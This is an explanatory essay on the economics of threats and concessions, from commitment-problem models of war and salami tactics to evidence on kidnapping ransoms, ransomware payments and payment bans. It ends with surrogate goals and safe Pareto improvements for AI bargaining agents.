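A threatener and a target who agree about the odds of winning a war may still fail to reach a deal if those odds are about to change. Suppose they share land that yields $100 a year, and both value a dollar next year at 90 cents today, so all its future yield is worth $1,000. A war costs each side $100 and gives the winner all the land. With even odds, fighting is worth $400 to each side, the same as $40 a year forever, so the bargaining range runs from $40 to $60 a year.

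Now suppose the threatener's chance of winning will rise to 80 percent next year and stay there. Fighting will then be worth only $100 to the target, or $10 a year, so the threatener will be able to take the other $90 of each year's yield. Even if the threatener lets the target have the whole yield this year, accepting is worth $100 + 0.9 × $100 = $190 to the target, while fighting now is worth $400. So the target attacks, although an even split forever would have been worth $500 to each side. In Fearon's model, where the threatener makes all the demands, the target attacks whenever it expects the threatener's chance of winning to rise above about 57 percent.

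The target attacks to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept, even if it doesn't expect the threatener ever to attack. Fearon notes that the target has a commitment problem too. If it could convince the threatener that it would fight next year rather than give up more than half, it would have no reason to fight now. He sees some of this logic in 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing army and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans. But he doubts that this logic caused the war by itself.

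### Salami tactics

In that example, the odds change for reasons unrelated to the concessions. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, considers concessions that themselves change the odds. Each year the threatener proposes a new division of the land, and the target accepts it or goes to war. The threatener needs time to turn new land into military strength, so its chance of winning is p(x), where x is the share it held the year before.

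The target accepts a division if keeping its remaining share this year and fighting next year is at least as good as fighting now. Suppose p(x) = x, so that a side with half the land wins half the time. A target with half the land gets $400 by fighting now. If it gives up 1 percent of the land, it gets $49 this year, and fighting next year will be worth $490 minus the $100 cost of war, or $390, which is worth $351 today. The total is $400, the same as fighting now, so it accepts. Giving up 2 percent would leave it with only $390, so it would refuse. The next year, with slightly less land, it faces the same choice and gives up another 1 percent. In general, the yearly slice is c₂(1 − δ)², where c₂ is the target's cost of war as a multiple of the annual yield, and δ is the value today of a dollar next year.

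This is usually called salami tactics. War never breaks out, because the threatener can always find a slice that isn't worth a war to the target, and would rather take it than pay for a war. But after 40 years the target has only a tenth of the land left. Fighting would then win the target $100 on average and cost it $100, so it gives up the rest.

If the two sides were dividing something that added no power, the threatener would take an extra $10 a year at once and could never take more. With salami tactics, it needs ten years to reach that amount, but it eventually leaves the target with nothing. The target's income is worth $400 today in both cases, because the threatener always pushes that value down to the value of fighting.

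How far the slicing goes depends on how strongly land affects the odds. The table starts from an even division.

| Effect of 10 more percentage points of land on the chance of winning | First slice | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.8% | Slices shrink, and the target keeps about 30% for good |
| 10 points | 1.0% | Slices stay the same, and the target gives up the rest after 40 years |
| 15 points | 0.7% | Slices grow, and the target gives up the rest after about 25 years |

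When land adds little to military strength, which Fearon calls defence dominance, a target that gives up land loses income faster than power. It becomes more willing to fight, and the demands eventually stop. Under offence dominance, land adds a lot to military strength, so each slice of land makes the next one easier to take. Because concessions are so dangerous, the target insists on smaller slices at first, but it can't credibly threaten a war over a small enough slice.

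In the last row, the threatener can grow only because it starts with more than 30 percent of the land. If it had less, it would have to keep conceding land itself until it had almost nothing. Fearon shows that the general pattern doesn't depend on who makes the offers, as long as both sides can always choose to fight and the land keeps moving in one direction. With enough defence dominance, the two sides approach a roughly equal division unless they start very far from it, whereas with enough offence dominance, the weaker side is nearly eliminated if the start is unequal.

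### When a small concession shifts the odds a lot

Salami tactics avoid war only if p(x) is continuous, meaning that a small enough piece of land changes the odds only slightly. Suppose a river divides the land in half between the two sides, and the threatener's army has grown enough to win a war 70 percent of the time. War would be worth $600 to the threatener and its half of the land is worth $500, so it will fight unless it gets more. Both sides would do better if the threatener got $70 a year for ever. But if it gets any land across the river, it will be certain to win a war, and will then accept no less than $90 a year. Even if the target could keep the whole yield for one last year, conceding would be worth only $190 to it, while fighting now is worth $200, so it fights rather than give up even a strip of riverbank.

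Fearon suggests that a similar fear may have contributed to the Winter War of 1939. Finland refused to give up some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns feared he would use them to press for more. Similarly, when land comes only in indivisible blocks, a patient enough target will refuse to give up even a small one, and war follows if the threatener would rather fight than go without it.

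Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that these wars share a mechanism. Let V be the value of everything the two sides have to divide, now and in the future. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the threatener and the target could each secure by fighting now, and M₁′ what the threatener could secure by fighting next year. The threatener can't credibly promise to accept less than M₁′ next year, so the most it can offer the target today is V − δM₁′. If this is less than M₂, no promise can prevent a war. We can rewrite the condition as

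δM₁′ − M₁ > V − (M₁ + M₂)

The left side is how much the threatener's power grows in a year, and the right side is what the two parties save by not fighting. At the river, the growth is 0.9 × $900 − $600 = $210, and the saving is $200.

In the earlier example, where the threatener's odds were about to rise from 50 percent, this condition holds only if those odds will reach about 77 percent. Between 57 and 77 percent, the target fights now if the threatener makes the offers, because the threatener would take too much next year. If the target makes the offers, it can keep enough to prefer peace.

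Powell applies the condition to three cases: expected changes in the odds, concessions that shift the odds, and situations where striking first is an advantage. The last case fits because a side that keeps talking gives the other a chance to strike. If war destroys a tenth of everything that follows and both sides are very patient, a shift of more than about 11 percentage points leads to war in all three cases. In Fearon's model, very patient sides may fight over a much smaller shift, because war brings a one-time loss that hardly matters to them. Powell's assumption seems more natural for wars that do lasting damage, and it suggests that an ordinary hill or river would rarely be worth a war.

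### Not knowing where the demands will stop

In these models, the target knows exactly what the threatener wants. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, considers a declining state that is unsure what a rising state wants, as Britain was in the 1930s. If the rising state has limited aims, the declining state would rather satisfy them than fight. If the aims are unlimited, it would rather fight, and do so early, because it is getting weaker. If it stands firm early, it enters any war stronger, but it is also more likely to fight a war it could have avoided. Powell finds that the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

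Suppose the threatener would stop after one more concession, and fighting now would cost the target $300 more than conceding. If the threatener wouldn't stop, conceding first would make the eventual war cost the target $100 more. Conceding is better if the chance that the threatener will stop is above one quarter. Each new demand lowers that chance and so weakens the case for conceding.

In his later article, Powell argues that uncertainty can't fully explain the war that followed. Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of Hitler's aims. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, learning those aims would have made a deal easier to reach.

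### Dividing the threat

A threatener can also divide the threat itself into small steps. Shavell and Spier found that a threatener who can't commit gets nothing from an all-or-nothing threat that would leave them worse off if carried out. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) shows that such a threatener can gain something by taking visible steps that each carry a small risk of disaster.

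Suppose a disaster would cost the threatener $1,000, and the target is paying it $50 a year, a stream worth $500. If the payments stop, the threatener won't cause the disaster outright, because it would lose $1,000 and gain nothing. But it will take a step that carries a 1 percent risk of disaster if the target would resume paying after the step and would never pay again if the threatener let a missed payment pass. The step costs the threatener $10 on average and protects a stream worth almost $500. The target can expect another step each time it refuses, so it does better to pay as long as the disaster would cost it more than the payments.

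Schwarz and Sonin illustrate this with the Chevalier d'Éon, a French diplomat in London who had secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. If he had published them all, both countries would have despised him as a traitor, so the king didn't take his demands seriously. D'Éon then published a pamphlet with a few fragments and hints, and France gave him an allowance and let him stay in England.

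The same model has another equilibrium in which the target never pays. The threatener then has no payments to protect, so even a 1 percent risk is a pure loss. A target is therefore still safe if it has convinced the threatener that it will refuse after every step. There is also little evidence that states can use this method. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, describing a book by Reiter that tests Schelling's ideas against history, reports essentially no cases in which brinkmanship led to successful coercion.

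Dividing a threat into steps lowers the probability with which a target can give in at random without making the threat profitable. If refusing a $50 demand led to certain disaster, costing the threatener $1,000, the limit would be 1,000/1,050, or about 95 percent. If refusal leads only to a step that costs the threatener $10 on average, the limit is 10/60, or about 17 percent.

### Paying to stop the shift in power

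Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025) argue in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* that slow shifts in power can also cause war if they go on long enough. In their model, the threatener becomes stronger only by spending money on arms, which it can do many times. Under what they call appeasement, the threatener keeps arming, and each year the target makes the smallest concession that avoids war. These concessions have to cover part of the cost of arming, because the threatener could instead fight immediately and spend that money on itself. Over many years, the target can lose more this way than it would in a war.

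The alternative is a grand bargain, in which the target offers more than it needs to every year as long as the threatener doesn't arm, and goes to war if the threatener does. Suppose the land again yields $100 a year, the target would win a war 60 percent of the time, and a war costs each side $5 a year for ever. Each round of arming costs the threatener $30 and raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and it can arm up to 12 times.

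| Target's response | Target's expected income | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Appeasement | Falls from $78 a year to $5 | $415 |
| War after the first round of arming | $50 a year | $500 |
| Grand bargain | Between $55 and $63 a year, for good | $550 to $630 |

The target gives up more at first under the grand bargain than under appeasement. In return, the threatener stops arming, and the two sides share what they would have spent on arms or lost in a war. The threatener keeps to the deal because arming would start a war. This threat is credible because the target would rather fight than face 11 more rounds of arming. If only one round were possible, the threat would not be credible, because the odds would already have shifted by the time the target could respond, and there would be no further shifts to prevent. War remains an equilibrium whenever this kind of bargain is possible, so the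 sides may still fail to reach a deal.

Frendem and his co-authors find both kinds of peace in the rivalry between Britain and Russia in Central Asia. In 1885 Britain let Russia keep Panjdeh, a district on the Afghan border, without limiting its troops or railways, and Russia went on expanding. The two countries' 1907 convention dealt with Afghanistan, Tibet and Iran together, and Russia agreed not to build railways in the British zone. Russia made no further significant demands in Central Asia and abandoned a planned railway to the Afghan border. But Russia had recently lost a war with Japan and Britain was worried about Germany, so the convention may not be the only cause of the peace.

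### Making a concession safer

The safest thing to concede is something that adds nothing to the threatener's power. Schwarz and Sonin prove that if concessions don't affect the odds of war, a steady stream of them can keep the peace even when both sides dislike risk. If they do, peace is still possible between sides that are indifferent to risk, although the concessions may have to grow over time. But a target that finds each loss more painful than the last may prefer to fight immediately. In their example, war always gives the threatener 2 more per period than it currently receives, so the concessions would have to grow forever.

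A target that concedes at random has to count this extra power as part of the threatener's gain. Suppose a threatener would gain nothing by leaving the target alone, would lose $100 by carrying out its threat, and demands something worth $100. Threatening is profitable only if the target concedes more than half the time, so the ceiling on the probability of conceding is one half. If the concession would also let the threatener extract another $300 later, its gain is $400 and the ceiling falls to one fifth.

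Paying in instalments gives the threatener a reason to keep its word. Suppose a war would be worth $400 to the threatener. If the target pays $400 at once, the threatener can take the money and start the war anyway. If the target instead pays slightly more than $40 a year for as long as there is peace, the threatener always has slightly more to lose than to gain by fighting. Some medieval cities bought peace from stronger neighbours with annual payments like these. The target can also make the instalments depend on other conduct, as a grand bargain does with arming. But instalments still reward the original demand. They make sense when the threatener would gain by fighting. If it would lose by carrying out its threat, the target should count all the instalments as the threatener's gain when it works out the ceiling.

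An outside enforcer could hold the threatener to its promise. Powell compares this to binding arbitration in a contract dispute. Arbitration saves both sides money if their chances are about the same as in court, but only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. States usually have no such enforcer.

Sometimes the threatener can solve the problem by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon interprets an old practice among European powers this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it. In the example where the threatener's odds were about to rise from 50 to 80 percent, it could avoid a war by transferring enough strength to the target to keep its own odds below 57 percent.

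## What do experiments and records show about concessions and later demands?

It is hard to tell from records whether concessions bring more demands, because targets who concede differ in other ways from those who refuse. Suppose criminals who extort firms by breaking into their computers return each year to 20 percent of firms with weak security and 5 percent of firms with strong security, whether or not the firms paid. If four fifths of the firms that paid have weak security, but only one fifth of those that refused, the criminals return to 17 percent of payers and 8 percent of refusers. Paying appears to double the risk of another attack, although it has no effect.

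Experiments can avoid the problem by assigning people to treatments at random, but nobody can do that with real hostages. Most of the data also compare full payment with refusal, so they are only indirect evidence about a target who pays with a calculated probability, or who accepts only deals that leave the threatener worse off than a fair deal would.

### Rejected offers in the ultimatum game

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average, and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. Responders rejected offers less often when the share offered or the total sum was larger.

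These averages are close to what the randomised rule requires, which is refusing slightly more than one time in six, as were the results for the $4 offers in the experiment described earlier. If every proposer had offered exactly 40 percent, a rejection rate of 16 percent would have left them with 50.4 percent of the money on average, almost the same as from an equal split. Some people accept such offers and others don't, and individual responders probably weren't choosing at random, but a proposer who can't tell them apart faces the same odds either way. The match is partly a coincidence, since the average covers many different offers.

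Proposers seem to take the risk of rejection into account. Another meta-analysis, Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011), found that people give away about 28 percent on average in the dictator game, where the other player has to accept any offer. Fear of rejection may therefore account for around 12 of the 40 percentage points, though the two figures come from different experiments. Oosterbeek and his co-authors found that inexperienced players offered more than experienced ones, perhaps because proposers learn how small an offer others will accept.

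Responders were also less willing to accept an offer when they had to state beforehand which offers they would take. This fits the earlier distinction between the best policy and the best act, since people are firmer when setting a policy than when responding to an actual offer. The main weakness of these experiments is that most involve strangers playing for small sums. They can't show whether someone who accepts a low offer will get a lower one from the same person next time.

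### Playing against an extortioner

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment on a longer relationship. Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer program, without being aware that their opponent was a program. Half faced an extortionate program. It rewarded cooperation often enough that a student would earn the most by always cooperating, but it cooperated less than the student did. In the harsher version, for every cent the student earned above the mutual-defection payoff, the program earned about three cents above it. The other students faced generous programs, which rewarded cooperation just as strongly but let the student earn at least as much as the program.

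The students cooperated in 34 percent of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68 percent against the generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than their opponents, but their earnings of about 20 cents a round were lower than the generous programs' almost 24 cents. A student who resisted the harsher extortionate program by cooperating 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

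This experiment is the closest laboratory evidence to the partial rules. Most students gave in partially, and extortion earned less than generosity. But the programs couldn't change their strategy, so the experiment doesn't show whether partial resistance would have persuaded an extortioner to stop. The sample was also small, with 30 students on each side of the comparison.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, got the opposite result when people played for much longer and knew their opponent was a computer. After some practice, people cooperated with extortionate programs about as often as with generous ones, and extortion earned more than generosity. One explanation is that people learn to settle for the best payoff available from an opponent they can't influence or punish. If so, threateners could gain by appearing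 mechanical, like the stone with a threat written on it.

Extortion can also work between people when one side has more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could replace the others after every ten rounds. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 became extortionate. They earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for the other 16, and their partners earned 16.1. However, these players chose whether to extort, and some may have done so because their partners were unusually cooperative. If so, the difference overstates what extortion would earn against an average partner.

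D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people tried to extort each other in several games but succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down. So whether targets resist seems to depend partly on whether giving in is their best reply.

Resistance may fail to discipline an extortioner who has something else to gain. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could win a €10 bonus for being more competitive. Those who behaved extortionately earned less from the game itself than generous players, because their partners retaliated. They still didn't become more cooperative, since the bonus more than made up for the loss.

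### Kidnapping by terrorists

In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016), the best-known statistical study of concessions to kidnappers, Brandt, George and Sandler divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions. They modelled the number of kidnappings over time, allowing the underlying rate to jump at unknown dates. They found that terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the range was 26 to 57 percent.

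The chief weakness is that nobody assigned the concessions at random. A terrorist group that is becoming stronger may both win more negotiations and kidnap more people, and a country may be more likely to pay if many of its citizens work in dangerous places. The model shows that kidnappings rose along with successful negotiations, but it can't fully separate the effect of the money from that of these conditions. Refusing concessions doesn't end kidnapping. The United States refuses them and still had more victims after 2001 than any other country, partly because terrorists also kidnap for publicity.

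Even if the estimates are right, they don't settle what a government should do. If paying increases kidnappings by 64 to 87 percent, refusers would face 53 to 61 percent as many as payers. By the earlier comparison, refusing loses less on average only if the ransom is more than that share of what the target loses by refusing. A family that pays $500,000 to save a relative, but would have paid $5 million, is far below that threshold, so paying loses less on average. A government might conclude the opposite because it also has to consider what terrorists will do with the money.

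### How ransom negotiators concede

Kidnapping for money alone has its own method of partial concession. Shortland (2019), in *Held to ransom*, asks how employers can free their staff without encouraging every gang in the region to target them repeatedly. Employers who buy kidnap insurance get help from professional negotiators, whose job is to free the hostage while keeping ransoms low and predictable.

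According to *The Price of a Life*, Shortland's chapter on bargaining, kidnappers release a hostage only when they think they have extracted all the money available. Negotiators therefore try to convince them that the family's funds are running out, for example by raising the offer in shrinking steps. A family might offer $40,000 and then add $20,000, $10,000 and $5,000, which suggests a limit of about $80,000 even if the family has more. A sudden jump to $200,000 would suggest that threats had worked and that more money was available. Shortland warns that very large ransoms can start a cycle of further kidnappings, abuse of hostages and rising demands.

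Shortland writes in The Conversation that families who set a limit, stick to it and hide some of their resources often get the hostage back for a small fraction of the first demand. They endure horrendous threats in the meantime, but Shortland thinks they would face these anyway. She told Marketplace (2019) that negotiators have another advantage over a family acting alone. The same groups kidnap repeatedly, so negotiators collect information about how each one behaves and what it expects.

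This method limits the reward for kidnapping but doesn't necessarily remove it. If an abduction costs a gang $30,000 and guarding the hostage costs $1,000 a day, a ransom of $80,000 is profitable unless the negotiation lasts at least 50 days. A Washington Times (2019) review of Shortland's book reports that 81 percent of kidnappings in 2016 ended within a week and only 4 percent lasted more than four weeks. By the standard of the partial rules, most of these ransoms probably still reward the kidnappers.

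The same review reports that deaths are rare, with 2.5 percent of cases ending in a death in one set of figures and between 0.3 and 3 percent at other firms. These numbers come from the industry, and insured employees differ from most other victims. Their employers have trained them, and they often don't know they are insured, so they can't reveal it. Insurers also keep most individual ransoms secret, so outsiders can't easily test whether disciplined bargaining reduces kidnappings or only lowers ransoms.

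### Governments and separatists

States face the same problem when several groups might demand autonomy or independence. In *Building Reputation* (2006), the political scientist Barbara Walter examined self-determination movements between 1956 and 2002. Governments were less likely to accommodate a group when more ethnic groups in the country might make demands later. In *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (2006), she found that a group was more likely to seek self-determination if the government had already given in to another group.

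Both findings fit the reputation models, but governments decide whom to accommodate, so a concession and the demands that follow it may share a cause. A government that is losing control of its territory may concede to one group and soon face demands from others who can see its weakness for themselves. In *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?* (2013), Erika Forsberg looked for a domino effect in worldwide data on territorial concessions and found no evidence of one, either within a country or across its borders. The studies may disagree partly because they count different things as concessions.

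Todd Sechser compiled more than 200 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state made demands of another under threat of force. The targets gave in about 40% of the time. Sechser argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) that strong states' threats often fail because the target expects an opponent that stays strong to make further demands. These records are poor evidence about the effect of past concessions because they may omit states that looked certain to give in and did so before any open threat, as well as states that were never threatened because they looked certain to refuse.

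Daryl Press doubts that past behaviour matters much. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), he studied how leaders judged their opponents during several crises, including those before the Second World War. He concluded that they looked mainly at the opponent's power and interests in the current dispute, not at whether it had backed down before. His evidence is detailed but comes from a handful of major crises. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo objected in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that reputation may matter mostly before a crisis, by influencing which states are challenged in the first place. Their statistical analysis found that states that had backed down were more likely to face later challenges. However, those states may have backed down because of some weakness the researchers can't measure, and that weakness could also explain the later challenges.

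### What happens to firms that pay

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. Records of ransomware attacks are better than those of kidnappings because there are thousands of attacks a year and most victims are organisations. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) combines reports to the Dutch police with the files of a firm that helps victims respond, covering 481 successful attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023.

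Of the 119 victims who paid, at least 9 (7.6 percent) then faced another demand from the same attackers. One had paid €10,000, and the attackers then asked for about €1.3 million, claiming that the first price was for a single server. The victim refused and spent €2.5 million to €3.5 million on recovery. Three others who paid never received a key to unlock their data, and eight received one that at first worked badly or not at all.

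Seventeen of the 481 organisations were attacked again, including both payers and non-payers. No payer was infected again within a year. Meurs and his co-authors conclude that payment probably didn't cause the repeat attacks, and point instead to weaknesses in the victims' networks. But seventeen cases are too few to rule out even a doubling of the risk, and victims may not have reported every later attack.

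Victims with working backups were much less likely to negotiate or pay, and backups were almost always missing or unusable in the cases where attackers demanded more money after being paid. So a payer who faced a second demand usually had little choice about the first.

Haggling also made a difference, but its effect is hard to separate from the victims' intentions. Of 237 published negotiations, none with ten or fewer messages ended in payment. Of those with more than 100 messages, about 45 percent did, and the median discount was 66 percent. Long conversations may produce discounts, but victims who want to pay also have more reason to keep talking.

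Criminals have a reason to keep their promises, because future victims won't pay a gang known to cheat. That reason is weaker when victims can't check whether a promise was kept. A firm can quickly test whether a key unlocks its files, but it can't verify that a thief has deleted every copy of stolen data. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that when police raided the gang LockBit in 2024, they found data that victims had paid it to delete. Coveware, which negotiates for victims, also describes the theft of data from the software company Klue in June 2026. Someone reportedly paid the thieves to delete the data, but a second gang turned out to have samples of it and the names of the affected customers.

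The South African company MIP Holdings also paid to have data deleted, but the gang later tried to extort the company's clients, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). A Coveware specialist told ASCII.jp about a victim who had paid eight times. Such cases show that further demands can follow a payment, but not how often they do. Veeam, which owns Coveware, tells companies that repeat targeting is the norm. The Dutch records don't support that claim for earlier attacks, but they end before much of the recent shift towards stealing data.

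### Fewer payments, more attacks

Estimates of how many victims pay differ widely because they count different victims. The Coveware figures in Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) cover only Coveware's own cases. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, reports a steep fall in ransom payments (TechRadar, *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*). The security firm S-RM saw payments rise in its own cases (IDM, *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply*). Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is a survey of 2,158 respondents in 17 countries.

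| Victims counted | Share who paid | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware's cases, second quarter of 2026 | 19% | 36% two years before |
| Chainalysis estimate for 2025 | 28% | 62.8% in 2024 |
| S-RM's cases in 2025 | 24% | 14% in 2024 |
| Sophos respondents whose data attackers had encrypted | 48% | About 50% over four years |

The survey figure is higher partly because it leaves out victims whose attackers failed to encrypt anything. Nobody knows which sample is most representative, but most victims now probably refuse to pay.

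Attacks have not become rarer. Gangs listed a record 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). This doesn't prove that refusing to pay fails to deter attacks. Gangs mainly list victims who haven't paid, so the lists grow when more victims refuse. For example, 4,000 attacks would leave 1,480 victims to list if 63 percent paid, and 2,880 if 28 percent paid. New tools may also have made attacks cheaper, and attacks might have risen even faster if more victims had paid.

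An attacker's revenue depends on the size of payments as well as the payment rate. Among Coveware's clients, the payment rate fell from 23 to 19 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, but the average payment rose from about $680,000 to $1.88 million. The average revenue per case therefore more than doubled, from about $157,000 to $357,000. A few very large payments, many of them by law firms, caused most of the increase. Extortion can remain as attractive as before when most targets refuse, if a few pay very large sums.

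### Banning payment

A single victim has little reason to refuse for the sake of deterrence. In 2023 attackers hit two large casino companies within days of each other. According to Veeam, one reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million. If those figures reflect what paying and refusing cost per attack, refusing saves a company money only if it cuts the number of attacks by more than 85 percent. Attackers who choose their victims opportunistically won't avoid one company that much because of its reputation for refusing.

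A ban is meant to solve this by making many targets refuse together. North Carolina barred its public bodies from paying ransoms, and Florida followed on July 1, 2022, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Ransomware*. StateScoop notes that North Carolina's law covers schools and universities but Florida's doesn't. That difference could help test whether bans work. If they deter attackers who know about them, attacks on schools should have fallen in North Carolina relative to Florida.

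In December 2026 the British government announced a ban on ransomware payments by the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* says the ban will make these organisations less attractive targets. The ban is not yet law. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* reports that the government will include it in the National Security Bill but hasn't given a timetable. Medium and large private businesses will have to report attacks but can still pay.

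The ban applies to a sector where payment appears to be common, at least internationally. Sophos found that 72 percent of state and local government organisations paid, more than in any other sector. But Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) describes a workshop of 38 people, mostly senior figures from industry, where some doubted that the ban would greatly reduce attacks. Most attackers don't single out Britain, and British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world's total. Attackers may also turn to private firms, in which case attacks on public bodies could fall while the total stayed the same. A fair test of the ban would therefore have to count attacks on both public bodies and private firms.

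Meurs and his co-authors worry that a ban would ruin unprepared victims, and suggest a legal cap or a tax on ransoms instead. With a cap, a victim could truthfully tell the attackers that the law forbids a larger payment. A cap is closer to the partial rules than a ban is, because it allows some payment but limits what the attackers gain. It would deter them only if it were low enough. If an attack costs $20,000 and one victim in five pays the maximum, the attackers would break even with a cap of $100,000 and profit with any higher one.

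## Can a threat be made harmless instead of being refused or paid?

Under every policy so far, a target that refuses a threat is still exposed to the harm. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that the target gives its agent, so that threats can be aimed at something the target doesn't care about. It is meant to leave the bargaining unchanged but remove the harm when bargaining fails.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain the idea with a business dispute. Bob has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose Bob has already made his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This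 threat costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and earn Alice $150, the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, and the agent gives in 60 percent of the time.

| | Threat of advertisements | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent gives in | 60% | 60% |
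| Alice's average gain | $50 | $50 |
| Bob's average loss | $520 | $120 |

The surrogate goal does not deter Alice, who makes $50 on average with or without it. The rules for partial concession are meant to remove that profit, and Bob can combine one of them with the surrogate goal. With these payoffs, the rule caps the probability of conceding at 100/250, or 40 percent. If the agent stays just below that cap and Alice makes the threat anyway, Bob loses about $680 on average without the surrogate goal and $80 with it.

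### Choosing a surrogate

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. According to its *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post a year later. Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, someone who might receive death threats comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so the new goal hardly ever interferes with the old ones. The person could instead object only to spheres that someone makes to carry out a threat, but that requires recognising threats, which is difficult.

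The surrogate must be separate from what the target really values. "Preventing murder" would be a bad surrogate for staying alive, because one death threat would endanger both. It also helps if the surrogate has no upper limit. If the target minds a large sphere more than a small one, a threatener who wants to make a stronger threat can threaten a bigger sphere and has less reason to add a death threat.

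The hardest requirement is that the surrogate be neither more nor less attractive to threaten than the original goal. If it is less attractive, threateners will stay with the original. If it is more attractive, the target will pay more. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) analyses the second problem with Nash's bargaining solution. Suppose carrying out the threat would cost the target T and the threatener C, and a number α between 0 and 1 measures how credible the threat is. The disagreement point is then −αT for the target and −αC for the threatener. If the target pays R to avoid it, their gains are αT − R and αC + R, and the product of these is largest when

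R = α(T − C)/2

If α is one half, T is $1,000 and C is $100, the target pays $225. If the threatener could carry out the surrogate threat for only $20, the payment would rise to $245.

Bob may not know what each threat would cost Alice. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names such private information as one of two main obstacles. Burning money avoids some of the difficulty, since burning $100 costs $100 whoever does it, while the price of a platinum sphere depends on the threatener's suppliers. But a threat may have drawbacks for Alice besides the expense. Death threats are illegal, for instance, and threats to make spheres might not be.

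Another problem arises when several people care about the same thing. If a woman and her relatives all want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate, a threat to kill her still puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat against a surrogate affects only one of them. The threatener may therefore prefer to threaten her life. The family could choose a common surrogate, but they would have to coordinate, and each member might gain by choosing a different one that attracts fewer threats.

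### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) turned the idea into a more general theory in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. In it, several principals each send a representative to play a game for them. They trust their representatives' skill but can't predict what will happen. Before the game, the principals can agree to tell their representatives to consider only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently than the principals do.

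An agreement like this is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every principal at least as well off, however the representatives would have played. DiGiovanni and colleagues state the definition for policies in general. Let p be the policies that the agents would originally have used, and Uᵢ(p) what agent i gets from them. A transformation f, which replaces each agent's policy with another, is a safe Pareto improvement if

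Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every agent i and every p

and at least one agent does strictly better for at least one p.

For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over land could hold a lottery for it, in which each has the same chance of winning as it would in a war. Suppose the land is worth $1,000, the odds are even, and a war would cost each side $100. The lottery is then worth $500 to each side, and the war $400. The countries only have to agree on the odds, not on a fair division of the land.

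In most games nobody can say what the representatives would have done, so Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions. First, representatives never use a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some other strategy whatever the other side does. Removing such strategies doesn't affect how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the strategies and in the zero point and unit of each player's utility scale. If every outcome of a new game is at least as good for everyone as its counterpart in the old one, and some are better, the principals can switch to the new game without predicting how either would end. Under some specific assumptions, finding such a game is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

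### Promises that others can check afterwards

A principal who agrees to change a representative's values has to prove the change is real, which might require letting others inspect the representative's reasoning. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (*Promises Made, Promises Kept*, 2025) look for improvements based on promises that others can check afterwards by observing how the game was played. A court could enforce such promises, and the principals could play the game themselves.

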